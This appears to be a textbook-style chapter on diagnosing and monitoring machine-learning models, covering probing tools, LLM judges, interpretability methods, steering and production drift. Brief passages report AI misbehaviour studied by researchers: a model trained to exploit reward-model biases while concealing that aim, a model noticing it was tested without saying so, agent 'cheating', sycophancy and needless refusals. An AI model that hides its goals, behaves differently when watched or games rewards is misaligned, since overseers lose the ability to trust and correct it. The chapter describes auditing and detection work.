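Another way to test an idea about a failure is to change a case and run the model again. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool developed at Google that lets people do this without writing code. It needs only a trained model and some data, with no access to the model's internals. Users can edit any value in a case, plot how the output changes as one feature varies, or find the most similar case that got the opposite prediction.

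To find that person, the tool adds up the differences between records, feature by feature. It divides each numeric difference by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, it adds 0 if the values match and, if they differ, the probability that two random records would match. Suppose age has a standard deviation of ten years and 60% of applicants own a home. If two applicants are five years apart in age and only one owns a home, the distance between them is 0.5 + (0.6² + 0.4²), or 1.02.

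Single probes of a model can give contradictory impressions. In Wexler and colleagues' census example, a neural network gave a person with $3,411 in capital gains a score of 0.336 for high income. Raising the gains to $20,000 lifted the score to 0.991, so more gains seemed to mean a higher prediction. But the most similar person with a high-income prediction had no capital gains. Plotting the score across the full range of gains explained both results. The network associated small gains with low income, large gains with high income, and zero gains, the value for 90% of people, with neither.

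The same kind of plot exposed a bug in a model already in use. A researcher saw a completely flat line for a feature that should have mattered, and discovered that the feature never reached the model outside training. In another case, students trained a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whether to frisk people they had stopped. The students expected race, age and gender to matter most, but for many records, changing only the officer's ID reversed the prediction. Wexler and colleagues selected these successes from their tool's users, so the cases don't show how often such probing finds anything.

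A probe can also create a case that could never occur. If the bank tests the model on a 22-year-old with a 20-year credit history, the model will still return a number, but nothing in the training data supports it. Whether the result is alarming or reassuring, it may not show how the model treats real customers.

Editing text to test a model can also produce unnatural inputs. Wu and colleagues took 192 errors in which BiDAF, a question-answering model, had chosen a distractor, and replaced each distractor with "#". The model switched to the right answer in 48% of them, which suggests that the distractor had caused those mistakes. In 29% it chose another wrong answer, and in 23% it chose the same phrase again, now containing "#". However, the strange symbol itself may have affected some of these answers. Polyjuice, a language model trained on pairs of related sentences, reduces this risk by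 writing realistic variations, and it revealed behaviours that human experts easily miss.

### Moving the decision threshold

The What-If Tool shows how error rates in different groups change as the user moves a decision threshold. In an invented example, a bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 0.4. Each group has 100 borrowers, of whom 80 repaid in group A and 60 in group B.

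| Group and threshold | Accepted | Accepted among those who repaid | Accepted among those who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, refuse above 0.4 | 78 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 |
| B, refuse above 0.4 | 50 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 8 of 40 |
| B, refuse above 0.5 | 68 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 14 of 40 |
| B, refuse above 0.6 | 78 | 57 of 60 (95%) | 21 of 40 |

With the same threshold for both groups, reliable borrowers in group B are three times as likely to be refused as those in group A. Raising B's threshold to 0.5 gives reliable borrowers in both groups the same chance of approval, a standard usually called equal opportunity. Raising it to 0.6 gives both groups the same acceptance rate, known as demographic parity. Each increase also lets in more people who will default, and no threshold for B meets both standards while A's stays at 0.4. The display shows this conflict, but the bank still has to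 choose between the standards, and the law may not allow it to set a different threshold for each group.

The figures also cover only people the bank chose to lend to. Toolmakers give relatively little attention to fairness. Of the 542 papers that Chatzimparmpas categorised, 29 dealt with fairness, compared with 87 on what-if questions.

An early version of the What-If Tool rearranged all the data points on the screen whenever the user moved a threshold. Users found this confusing, so the designers replaced the points with tables and curves of the error rates.

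### Comparing two models case by case

Suppose a retrained loan model scores 93% on the same 1,000 loans, one point better than the old one. It may have fixed 40 errors and made 30 new ones. If both models were equally good, each of these 70 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would occur more than a quarter of the time. The improvement could therefore be luck. The 30 new errors are still worth reading, especially if most of them affect one group of customers.

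Slice Finder can search for groups of cases on which a new model does worse than the old one if the developer gives it the new model's loss minus the old model's loss on each case. The What-If Tool plots one model's scores against the other's, so cases on which they disagree lie far from the diagonal. An engineer used it to compare two models that predict a patient's health measurement from an earlier measurement, and noticed that one model's predictions were almost always higher than the other's. A bug had swapped the first and last measurements in that model's data, so it had learned to predict the earlier measurement from the later one. Its test score had looked reasonable because the same faulty code had prepared the test data.

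### Answers with no single correct label

Unlike the question of whether a loan defaulted, a chatbot question such as "Can I pause my repayments?" has many good answers. Developers often use another language model, the judge, to compare a new model's answers with an older one's. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google does this. Given a prompt and both answers, the judge picks the better answer and generates a reason. Software converts each verdict to a score, from 1.5 for "A is much better" to −1.5 for "B is much better", and averages the scores from several runs. Model A wins if the average is above 0.3, model B wins if it is below −0.3, and anything between is a tie.

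The result is a single win rate, which can hide failures as easily as accuracy does. LLM Comparator breaks the win rate down by type of prompt, such as coding or email writing. It also groups the judge's reasons under headings such as "is more concise" and counts how often each favours A or B. To check what a heading means in practice, users can look for phrases that one model uses far more than the other, or write a small test, such as one that checks for bulleted lists.

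These summaries leave out some of the disagreement between runs. If the judge prefers A in four runs (1.0 each) and B in two (−1.0 each), the average is 0.33 and A wins. The table then summarises only the four reasons that favour A, and the user has to open the details to see the other two. A language model writes the reasons, another condenses them and a third names the groups, so errors can enter at each step.

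More than 400 people at Google used the tool in its first three months. Kahng and colleagues watched six of them analyse their own recent evaluations. One participant, whose model had lost to an older one overall, read its worst-rated answers and noticed that it gave only code where the older model added explanations. The grouped reasons supported this. Another participant hid the judge's scores and guessed them before looking, which is a good way to notice when the judge is wrong.

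Three of the six first checked for known faults, for example by searching for "I'm sorry" to find needless refusals. This is quick and catches old faults that return, but it won't reveal new kinds of fault. ChainForge, an open-source tool, makes broader comparisons easier. It sends many variations of a prompt to several models and shows the answers side by side.

### Sorting thousands of bad answers

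Even after a judge has picked out the bad answers, there may be too many to read. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to find the first major error in each wrong answer and give it a short label. The first error matters most because it may cause later ones. For example, a model that picks the wrong column from a spreadsheet will also reach the wrong conclusion. The language model then merges similar labels into broader categories and assigns every error to one of them.

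The categories are useful because two models with the same accuracy could need different repairs. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), most failures on simple descriptive tasks came from choosing or applying the wrong method of analysis, while on harder tasks the models more often misjudged how variables were related.

Automatic labels can be unreliable, so *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which analyses the failures of AI agents, collects several labels for each failure and takes the most common one. Voting reduces random errors but doesn't correct mistakes that the labelling model makes consistently.

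In *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025), people first read the model's errors, then record what they find in a yes/no table. Each row is a test case, each column is a property that seems to cause trouble, and the model's score is at the end of the row. Developers can compare a new model's scores against the same table without rereading every case. If the low scores don't match any column, they read those cases and add a new column.

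### Checking and adjusting the judge

A judge has weak slices too. In *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026), six people checked a language-model judge on 39 comparisons, of which 33 produced a majority verdict. These are some of the results:

| Task | Comparisons with a human majority | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 8 | 8 |
| Translation | 7 | 7 |
| Relevance rating | 4 | 2 |
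| Document revision | 5 | 1 |
| All tasks | 33 | 26 |

Most of the 39 comparisons were contested or low-confidence, so 26 out of 33 probably understates how often the judge agrees with people on ordinary cases. Five comparisons are too few to give a reliable rate for document revision, but they give a developer reason to check that task before trusting the judge's scores for it. The human annotators had no majority in the remaining six comparisons, so the judge's agreement with them can't be measured there.

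EvalGen, a 2024 interface built into ChainForge, helps people adjust the criteria a judge uses. It suggests criteria for a task and lets the user edit them. For each criterion, it writes several checks, either as code or as instructions to a judge. The user marks a sample of answers as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. In a study with nine practitioners, people changed their criteria while marking because they saw faults in the answers that they hadn't anticipated. Marks from early in a session may reflect standards that the user has since abandoned.

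Choosing the best of several checks can again produce a chance finding. A check that works no better than a coin toss has a 2% chance of agreeing with at least 15 of the developer's 20 marks. With ten such checks, there is a 19% chance that at least one will. The developer therefore needs a second set of answers to confirm the choice, and should mark them only after the criteria have stopped changing.

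## Viewing and changing the internals of language models

Suppose the bank has a chatbot, and tests show that it gives bad advice to customers who ask to pause their repayments. The tests compare outputs, so they can't show what happens inside the model. The model splits the question into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through dozens of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. With 20 tokens, 30 layers and 4,000 numbers per list, one short question produces 2.4 million activations.

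Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a network's parts produce its outputs. They look for internal features, which are patterns in the activations that match concepts people recognise. Unlike the bank's input features, these form during training.

A neuron is a unit whose activation is one number. Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 are active together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread", so neuron 1 responds to both cats and chairs.

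### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate such combinations. Its encoder takes the activations x and computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The dot product eᵢ·x measures how well the activations match the pattern eᵢ that the feature reads. The constant cᵢ sets a threshold, and everything below it becomes zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from these strengths:

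x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the pattern that feature i adds, and b is a constant. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that only a few features are active for any token. The penalty includes the length of each pattern, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could reduce it by making the strengths smaller and the patterns longer.

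In the three-neuron example, let "cat" read and add the pattern (1, 1, 0), "chair" (1, 0, 1) and "bread" (0, 1, 1). Let every threshold cᵢ be −2 and b be 0.

| Activations | Cat | Chair | Bread | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 2, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |

The encoder separates "cat" from "chair" in the second row although they share a neuron, but it misses the weak "cat" in the third. The penalty makes these features better than a plain copy of the neurons. Copying (2, 2, 0) one neuron at a time takes two features of strength 2, for a penalty of 4λ, while a single "cat" feature of strength 2 has a penalty of 2.8λ. Raising λ leaves fewer active features for a person to read but more of the activations unexplained.

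### What a feature page shows

After training, a feature is only a number and a pair of patterns, so someone has to work out what it stands for. Software usually runs a large collection of texts through the model, picks the passages in which the feature is strongest, asks a language model what those passages have in common, and uses the answer as the feature's label.

Neuronpedia, an open platform for this kind of research, gives each feature a page. The page shows the top passages below the feature's label, with the tokens coloured by the feature's strength. It also lists the words whose probability the feature raises or lowers most. Neuronpedia computes this list by taking the dot product of dᵢ with each word's output vector, so the list covers only the feature's direct effect on the next token and leaves out its effects through later layers. Users can also type in their own sentence to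 see whether the feature responds.

It helps to see both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it makes more likely, because the inputs alone can look unrelated. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that activates on prompts about a password cracker and the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron's automatic label, which a model wrote from the inputs alone, doesn't mention the name.

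A user can also test a feature's label by looking for text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents an interface for searching for a concept, inspecting the matching features and checking them on new text. In one example, a user interested in superheroes found a feature that responded strongly to their names, and turning it up made the model produce such characters. Most related features were distant from this one and had poor labels, but one was close enough to interest the user. On new text, that feature responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to a traditional hero like Hercules, so the label "heroes", which the top passages alone could easily have suggested, would have been wrong.

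Astral Codex Ten recounts that many features have turned out to be less precise than their labels, and that different teams' maps of the same model have disagreed. A sparse autoencoder can even extract features that look meaningful from an untrained network with random parameters, partly because some of the structure comes from the input text. Convincing examples of a feature are therefore weak evidence that the model computes with it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* recommends asking whether the feature has a causal role in the answer, and whether the model uses the same feature in different contexts.

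### The dispute over neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face.

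On this view, most neurons that look mixed began with one concept and extended to related ones. One neuron came to respond to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a "pole". A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

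The estimate also depends on how many weak activations count and on how broad "one job" may be. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, points out that the 90% share of readable neurons isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% that Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found in 2023. The earlier figure comes from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Cammarata has now used modern AI tools on a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model and puts the share at about 70%. Better tools evidently explain a lot of the change, but a more generous standard might too.

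Experiments that switch neurons off depend less on definitions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because an overly broad description can still pass, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to cats. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

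Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, reach a more limited conclusion. A neuron may do unrelated things in different contexts, but it contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. An interface could therefore show a neuron's meaning in the current sentence even if no single label fits every context. *Part 1* also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can read them but has to open more than one page to do so.

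Neurons have a practical advantage as the unit to display because the model itself computes their values, so there is no reconstruction error and no second network to train. Nanda's other objection, that understanding some of what a unit does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, also applies to features. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average, and a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would hardly affect it.

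### Tracing one answer

A feature page describes one part of the model across many texts. An attribution graph shows how such parts combined to produce a particular output. Anthropic (2025) describes this as two steps, first finding the features and then finding the circuits through which they interact.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders make the second step difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each autoencoder feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input. A map of all those connections would be far too large to read. A transcoder avoids this by predicting a layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. When researchers replace the layers with transcoders and hold the rest of the calculation fixed for one prompt, the influence of one feature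 on another is the strength of the first times the weight of the connection between them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper from the same Anthropic team, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph has features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". With invented numbers, the contributions to a feature that promotes "Austin" might look like this:

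| Source | Strength × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Capital | 2 × 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dallas, directly | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Twenty minor features | – | 0.2 |
| Error the transcoders leave | – | 0.7 |

Real graphs start with far more entries, so the user first prunes them. Software ranks the features by their influence on the answer, and the user sets a cut-off that removes the weakest. Dropping the twenty minor features above loses about 6% of the total. The user then groups features that seem to play the same role, for instance by merging six features about Texas cities, food and politics into one box called "Texas". This makes the graph readable, but the boxes and their names are the user's interpretation.

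The last stage is to test the interpretation on the original model. The researchers replaced the activity of the "Texas" box with that of "California", and the answer changed to "Sacramento", as expected if the "Texas" box matters. Without such a test, the graph describes only the transcoders, which may reach the same answer differently from the model.

Even a careful graph leaves out some of the computation. A fifth of the total in the table comes from transcoder error, which has no label. The original method also holds attention fixed. Attention moves information from one token to another, so a graph could show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence without showing why attention moved it there. The later *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) tries to fill this gap by also replacing GPT-2's attention components with transcoders. The transcoders that determine where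 the model attends have about 10 to 20 active features per token.

Reading the graphs is slow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand each circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. The Anthropic team found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples come from the better cases. If every graph takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, an engineer would spend about twelve hours for each useful one.

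Newer tools may make this less work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations, have replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia hosts their results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits directly through neurons, which they found to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. This removes the need for transcoders, but a person or an AI agent still has to interpret the result.

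### Adding a direction

Replacing "Texas" with "California" is one way of changing a model from the inside. Activation steering is simpler. While the model runs, software adds a multiple of a direction to its activations at some layer:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the original list of activations for a token, v is the direction and a sets the strength. A negative a suppresses the concept. The direction can be the vector that a feature or neuron adds to the activations. It can also be a difference, such as the model's average activations when it answers politely minus its average activations when it answers rudely. The parameters don't change, and setting a back to zero restores the model's original behavior.

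When a multiple a of a vector v is added to a model's activations h, a small a may have no visible effect, and a large one can ruin the output. Most language models rescale the activations to a standard length before the next computation, so a large addition shrinks what was already there. Suppose h has length 10, and v has length 1 and is at right angles to h. If a is 100 and the sum is rescaled to length 10, the part that came from h shrinks from length 10 to about 1.

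| Strength a | Share of squared length due to v | Original content remaining after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 98% |
| 10 | 50% | 71% |
| 50 | 96% | 20% |

At a steering strength of 2, the model keeps nearly all its information about the customer's question. At 50, most of that information is too weak to use, and the answer may be repetitive or off topic. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude so much that the model described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form.

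Side effects can start well before that point because directions overlap. A common score for how strongly a concept u is present is h·u / ‖u‖². Adding a·v to h changes the score by a(v·u) / ‖u‖². If "polite" and "agrees with the customer" both have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, adding 10 units of politeness also adds 3 units of agreement. The bank's chatbot might then be polite but wrongly tell customers they may skip payments.

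In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias. Moderate steering changed the model's answers with little loss of ability, but stronger steering reduced its ability. Steering some features also affected kinds of bias unrelated to their labels, which a user who checked only the intended effect would have missed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that well-chosen neurons steer a model about as well as trained directions do. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

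An interface can let people adjust a model's activations with sliders, without seeing the mathematics. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool, has the model produce several drafts for the user's prompt and finds the directions along which the model's activations vary most across them. It labels these directions, removes duplicates and gives each a slider. A slider from "detached" to "intimate" might help a writer recognise a problem in a draft that they couldn't have named. But a direction may mix several qualities. If the intimate drafts also happened to be longer, the slider would probably change the length too.

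### Studies with people

One way to test whether tools for examining and changing a model's internals help people discover a fault is to plant one and ask teams to look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the known biases of the scoring models that developers use in training, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams who knew nothing about the aim had three days to investigate.

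Three of the teams had the model's parameters and training data and could use sparse autoencoders, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team. The exercise also doesn't separate the effect of seeing internal features from that of searching the training data, which can reveal a planted objective by itself.

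AI agents now do some of this auditing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations in sentences instead of numbered features. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards both copies when the result matches the original. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, agents that could read these descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the models' training data.

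Anthropic also used the descriptions before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but didn't mention it in its output. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, which was necessary because training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true. In a simpler approach, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helps an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning added.

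Other interfaces are for people who use a chatbot. Monitor, which the research lab Transluce released in 2024, shows the concepts active while a Llama model answers. When the model wrongly said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, Monitor displayed groups of neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Suppressing such neurons corrected the answer. They plausibly contributed to the error, but one corrected answer doesn't show that such displays generally help users understand a model better.

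In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a display of a language model's traits on 246 people. It covers six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each trait has a direction v, which is the model's average activations when it shows the trait minus its average activations when it shows the opposite trait. The trait's score is h·v / ‖v‖², where h is the model's activations just before it starts its reply.

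Each participant read a chatbot's standing instructions, rated the six traits, chatted for ten minutes and rated them again. Everyone did this once without a display. In a second session, 81 people again saw no scores, 85 saw a fixed diagram of the scores before the conversation, and 80 saw a diagram that changed with every message, along with a history of each trait. The displays reduced the gap between people's ratings and the model's internal scores by 0.36 standard deviations, which means that an average person with a display rated the traits more accurately than about 64% of people without one. The gap was 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the changing diagram than with the fixed one. The displays also reduced overconfidence.

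People who saw the scores were thus graded against those same scores. If the display had shown a flattering chatbot as honest, a participant who copied it would have got a better result. Karny and colleagues checked the scores against chatbots instructed to show a trait at a level from 1 to 10, and the scores closely matched the instructed levels. But in simulated conversations with the ordinary assistant, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the model hardly became more sycophantic or the score did not reflect the change. Independent judges could determine which by rating the conversations without seeing the scores.

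An earlier study by the same team suggests that users may like such a display without acting on it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 people design a chatbot for emotional support, some with a diagram of the traits their instructions were likely to produce. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, so they could have learned a lot from the diagram. It increased their trust in the chatbot but didn't change how they revised its instructions.

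## After release: monitoring and steering a model in use

Once the bank puts its loan model and chatbot into use, they handle cases that nobody has labelled. The loan model will keep returning probabilities without an error message even if they no longer mean anything, so the bank has to judge the model from what it can observe.

The bank has the applications and the model's estimates immediately. Outcomes take longer, since a borrower may repay for a year and a half before defaulting, and they exist only for people who got a loan. If the bank reacts to a warning by refusing a whole group, it also stops learning how that group would have repaid. Complaints come sooner, but only from customers who notice a mistake, and people who were wrongly refused often can't tell. A chatbot produces conversations and perhaps ratings, but there is seldom a correct answer to compare its replies with. An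 agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a payment system, also leaves a record of its steps.

### Drift in inputs and drift in outcomes

Monitoring tools for models like the bank's check mainly for drift. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, distinguish several kinds. Feature drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(x), compared with the training data or an earlier period, such as when more self-employed people apply for loans. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), such as when higher interest rates make self-employed people more likely to default.

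A common measure of feature drift is the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst divides a feature into groups and compares each group's share of recent cases, p, with its share of the reference data, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

No term can be negative, because p − q and ln(p/q) always have the same sign. Suppose half the borrowers in the training data were self-employed, and now 70% of applicants are. The index is

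(0.7 − 0.5) ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 is large, so 0.17 is worth investigating. These cut-offs don't account for the number of cases. With ten equal income bands and no real change, the index averages about 0.2 for 50 new applicants but about 0.01 for 1,000. Significance tests are too sensitive when there are many cases. With 100,000 applicants, a test would flag a move from 50% to 51% self-employed, which has an index of 0.0004 and would hardly matter to the bank.

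The index also doesn't measure outcomes. Suppose 10% of salaried borrowers and 20% of self-employed borrowers defaulted in the training data, and the model learned these rates correctly. In the last two rows of this invented example, the rate for self-employed borrowers has risen to 30%.

| Situation | Self-employed | PSI | Model's average estimate | Defaults that eventually occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
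| Training data | 50% | – | 15% | 15% |
| Only the inputs change | 70% | 0.17 | 17% | 17% |
| Only the relation changes | 50% | 0 | 15% | 20% |
| Both change | 70% | 0.17 | 17% | 24% |

If only the inputs change, the alarm goes off although the model is still right. If both the inputs and their relation to defaults change, the bank sees the same alarm and can't tell the two cases apart until loans start to fail. If only the relation changes, the alarm doesn't go off. The bank can shorten the wait by using an early sign such as missed first payments, but somebody has to check how well that sign predicts defaults, and that link may also change over time.

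### From an alarm to a cause

A useful display helps an engineer trace an alarm to its cause. Say the index for income jumps to 0.3. A histogram shows that the extra cases all have an income of zero, and a daily chart shows that they began on a Tuesday. Splitting the data by where people applied shows that all the zeros come from the mobile app, which was updated that day. A few individual records show an empty income field that the software fills with zero. The bank should fix the app, because retraining would fit the model to the false zeros. A slow rise in the index across the website, the app and the branches would point to a real change in who applies.

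*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) describes engineers working in much this way, based on interviews with 18 of them. They split the data by customer group to find what the failures have in common. One engineer noticed that a dataset included only 40 of the 50 US states it should have covered. Another found that half the values in one field had been missing for a long time.

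Yuan and colleagues describe OoDAnalyzer, which detects images that the training data doesn't cover well and arranges them in context in a grid, so that the analyst can see what makes them unfamiliar.

The search for the cause of a problem often stalls between teams. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that separate tools tend to monitor the data systems, the model and the rules for its use. An engineer who sees an anomaly in one tool may be unable to tell a failed data transfer from a real change in the population. Naveed and colleagues' review of 94 academic and industry sources lists 19 challenges, of which finding the faulty component is the most widely reported, mentioned in 31 sources.

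### Alarm fatigue

If the bank runs 100 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about one false alarm a day. If a serious fault occurs twice a year, the engineers will see roughly 180 false alarms for every real one.

One engineer interviewed by Shankar and Garcia said, "You typically ignore most alerts", and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. Another said that nobody knows where to set the alert thresholds. When the person who chose them leaves the company, colleagues may not understand what they were for. In one team, new engineers found their first on-call shifts so stressful that newcomers now start by shadowing someone who knows the usual patterns. That company was also developing a second model to hide types of alert that engineers had rarely acted on. The model would reduce unnecessary alerts, but it could also hide a rare type that matters.

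Experienced engineers preferred to read and filter the alerts themselves, since they can learn something about the state of the system even from a false alert. Other teams silence their alerts and then miss real drops in performance.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. The practitioners complained of thresholds that are hard to set, extra work and alert fatigue. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use are not monitored at all.

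There is little evidence on how well the tools work. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live use. Vendors' websites account for many of the untested claims, especially about language models.

### Steering without retraining

Even when engineers know what is wrong, retraining can take too long. One engineer interviewed by Shankar and Garcia had a model that failed to recognise the Egyptian president because his name has many spellings. Retraining would have meant relabelling the data, so the engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. Another engineer's customer-support chatbot tended to invent opening hours, so a filter blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. Teams also keep an older or simpler model ready in case the current one fails.

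Such fixes accumulate. One engineer said removing old filters was too risky even after the model had improved, because nobody could predict what else would break. A record of why each rule exists, with a date for testing whether it is still needed, would make removal easier.

**Thresholds** are the easiest thing to change in a model that returns probabilities. In the example above, the default rate among self-employed borrowers rose from 20% to 30%, which multiplies their odds of default by about 1.7. If everyone's odds in this group rose by that factor, an applicant whose true risk is 0.4 now gets an estimate of 0.28. The bank can refuse self-employed applicants with estimates above 0.28 until it has enough new outcomes to retrain the model. But changing the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks those applicants, so it won't help if the default rate rose much more among builders than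 among accountants.

**Human review** suits doubtful cases. Suppose 50 of the model's 80 errors in 1,000 test loans fall among the 200 applicants whose estimates lie closest to the threshold, so the model is right about 75% of them. If a loan officer decides only those 200 cases, the other 30 errors remain, because their estimates lie further from the threshold. An officer who is right 85% of the time would reduce the total to 60 errors, but one who is right 70% of the time would raise it to 90. The bank needs to measure the officer's accuracy as well as the model's, under working conditions, because seeing the model's estimate or explanation may change the officer's decisions.

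**Prompts** play a similar role for chatbots. If the bank's chatbot tells customers they may skip a payment, a developer can add a standing instruction against it, but this may also make the chatbot evasive about legitimate payment holidays. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes tools that sample and score live answers and compare versions of a prompt on real traffic, but says that few organisations reliably monitor quality beyond error rates and response times. Samples of live answers, like samples of training text, can miss rare faults.

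### Records of what an agent did

An agent can do harm before it gives a final answer, so its operator also needs to see the steps it takes. A sample log in *Agent System Operations* (2026) shows an agent splitting a refund request into a check of the refund policy, a call to the payment system and a verification. A person could read that log in a minute, but according to Transluce, a single log can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

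Docent, a tool from the same lab, can summarise, group and search such records. A user can start with a vague concern such as "cheating" and refine it into a detailed procedure that a language-model judge applies to every run. Outside researchers used it on 2,184 records for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They started with simple questions, such as whether the agent had checked its work, and usually ended with a full decision tree for the judge. They then compared how often agents succeeded with and without each behaviour. This comparison can suggest what to fix, but the behaviour may not be what causes the difference, since agents may check their work more on tasks that are easy to check.

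Inspect Scout, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, scans thousands of records for specified behaviours. One of its scanners looks for cases where a model refuses a task because of its safety rules rather than because it can't do it.

Better displays also make single runs quicker to read. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about a run, compared with 145 seconds using an existing dashboard. But looking up facts about a run is easier than noticing that something is wrong with it.

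### Going back to a step

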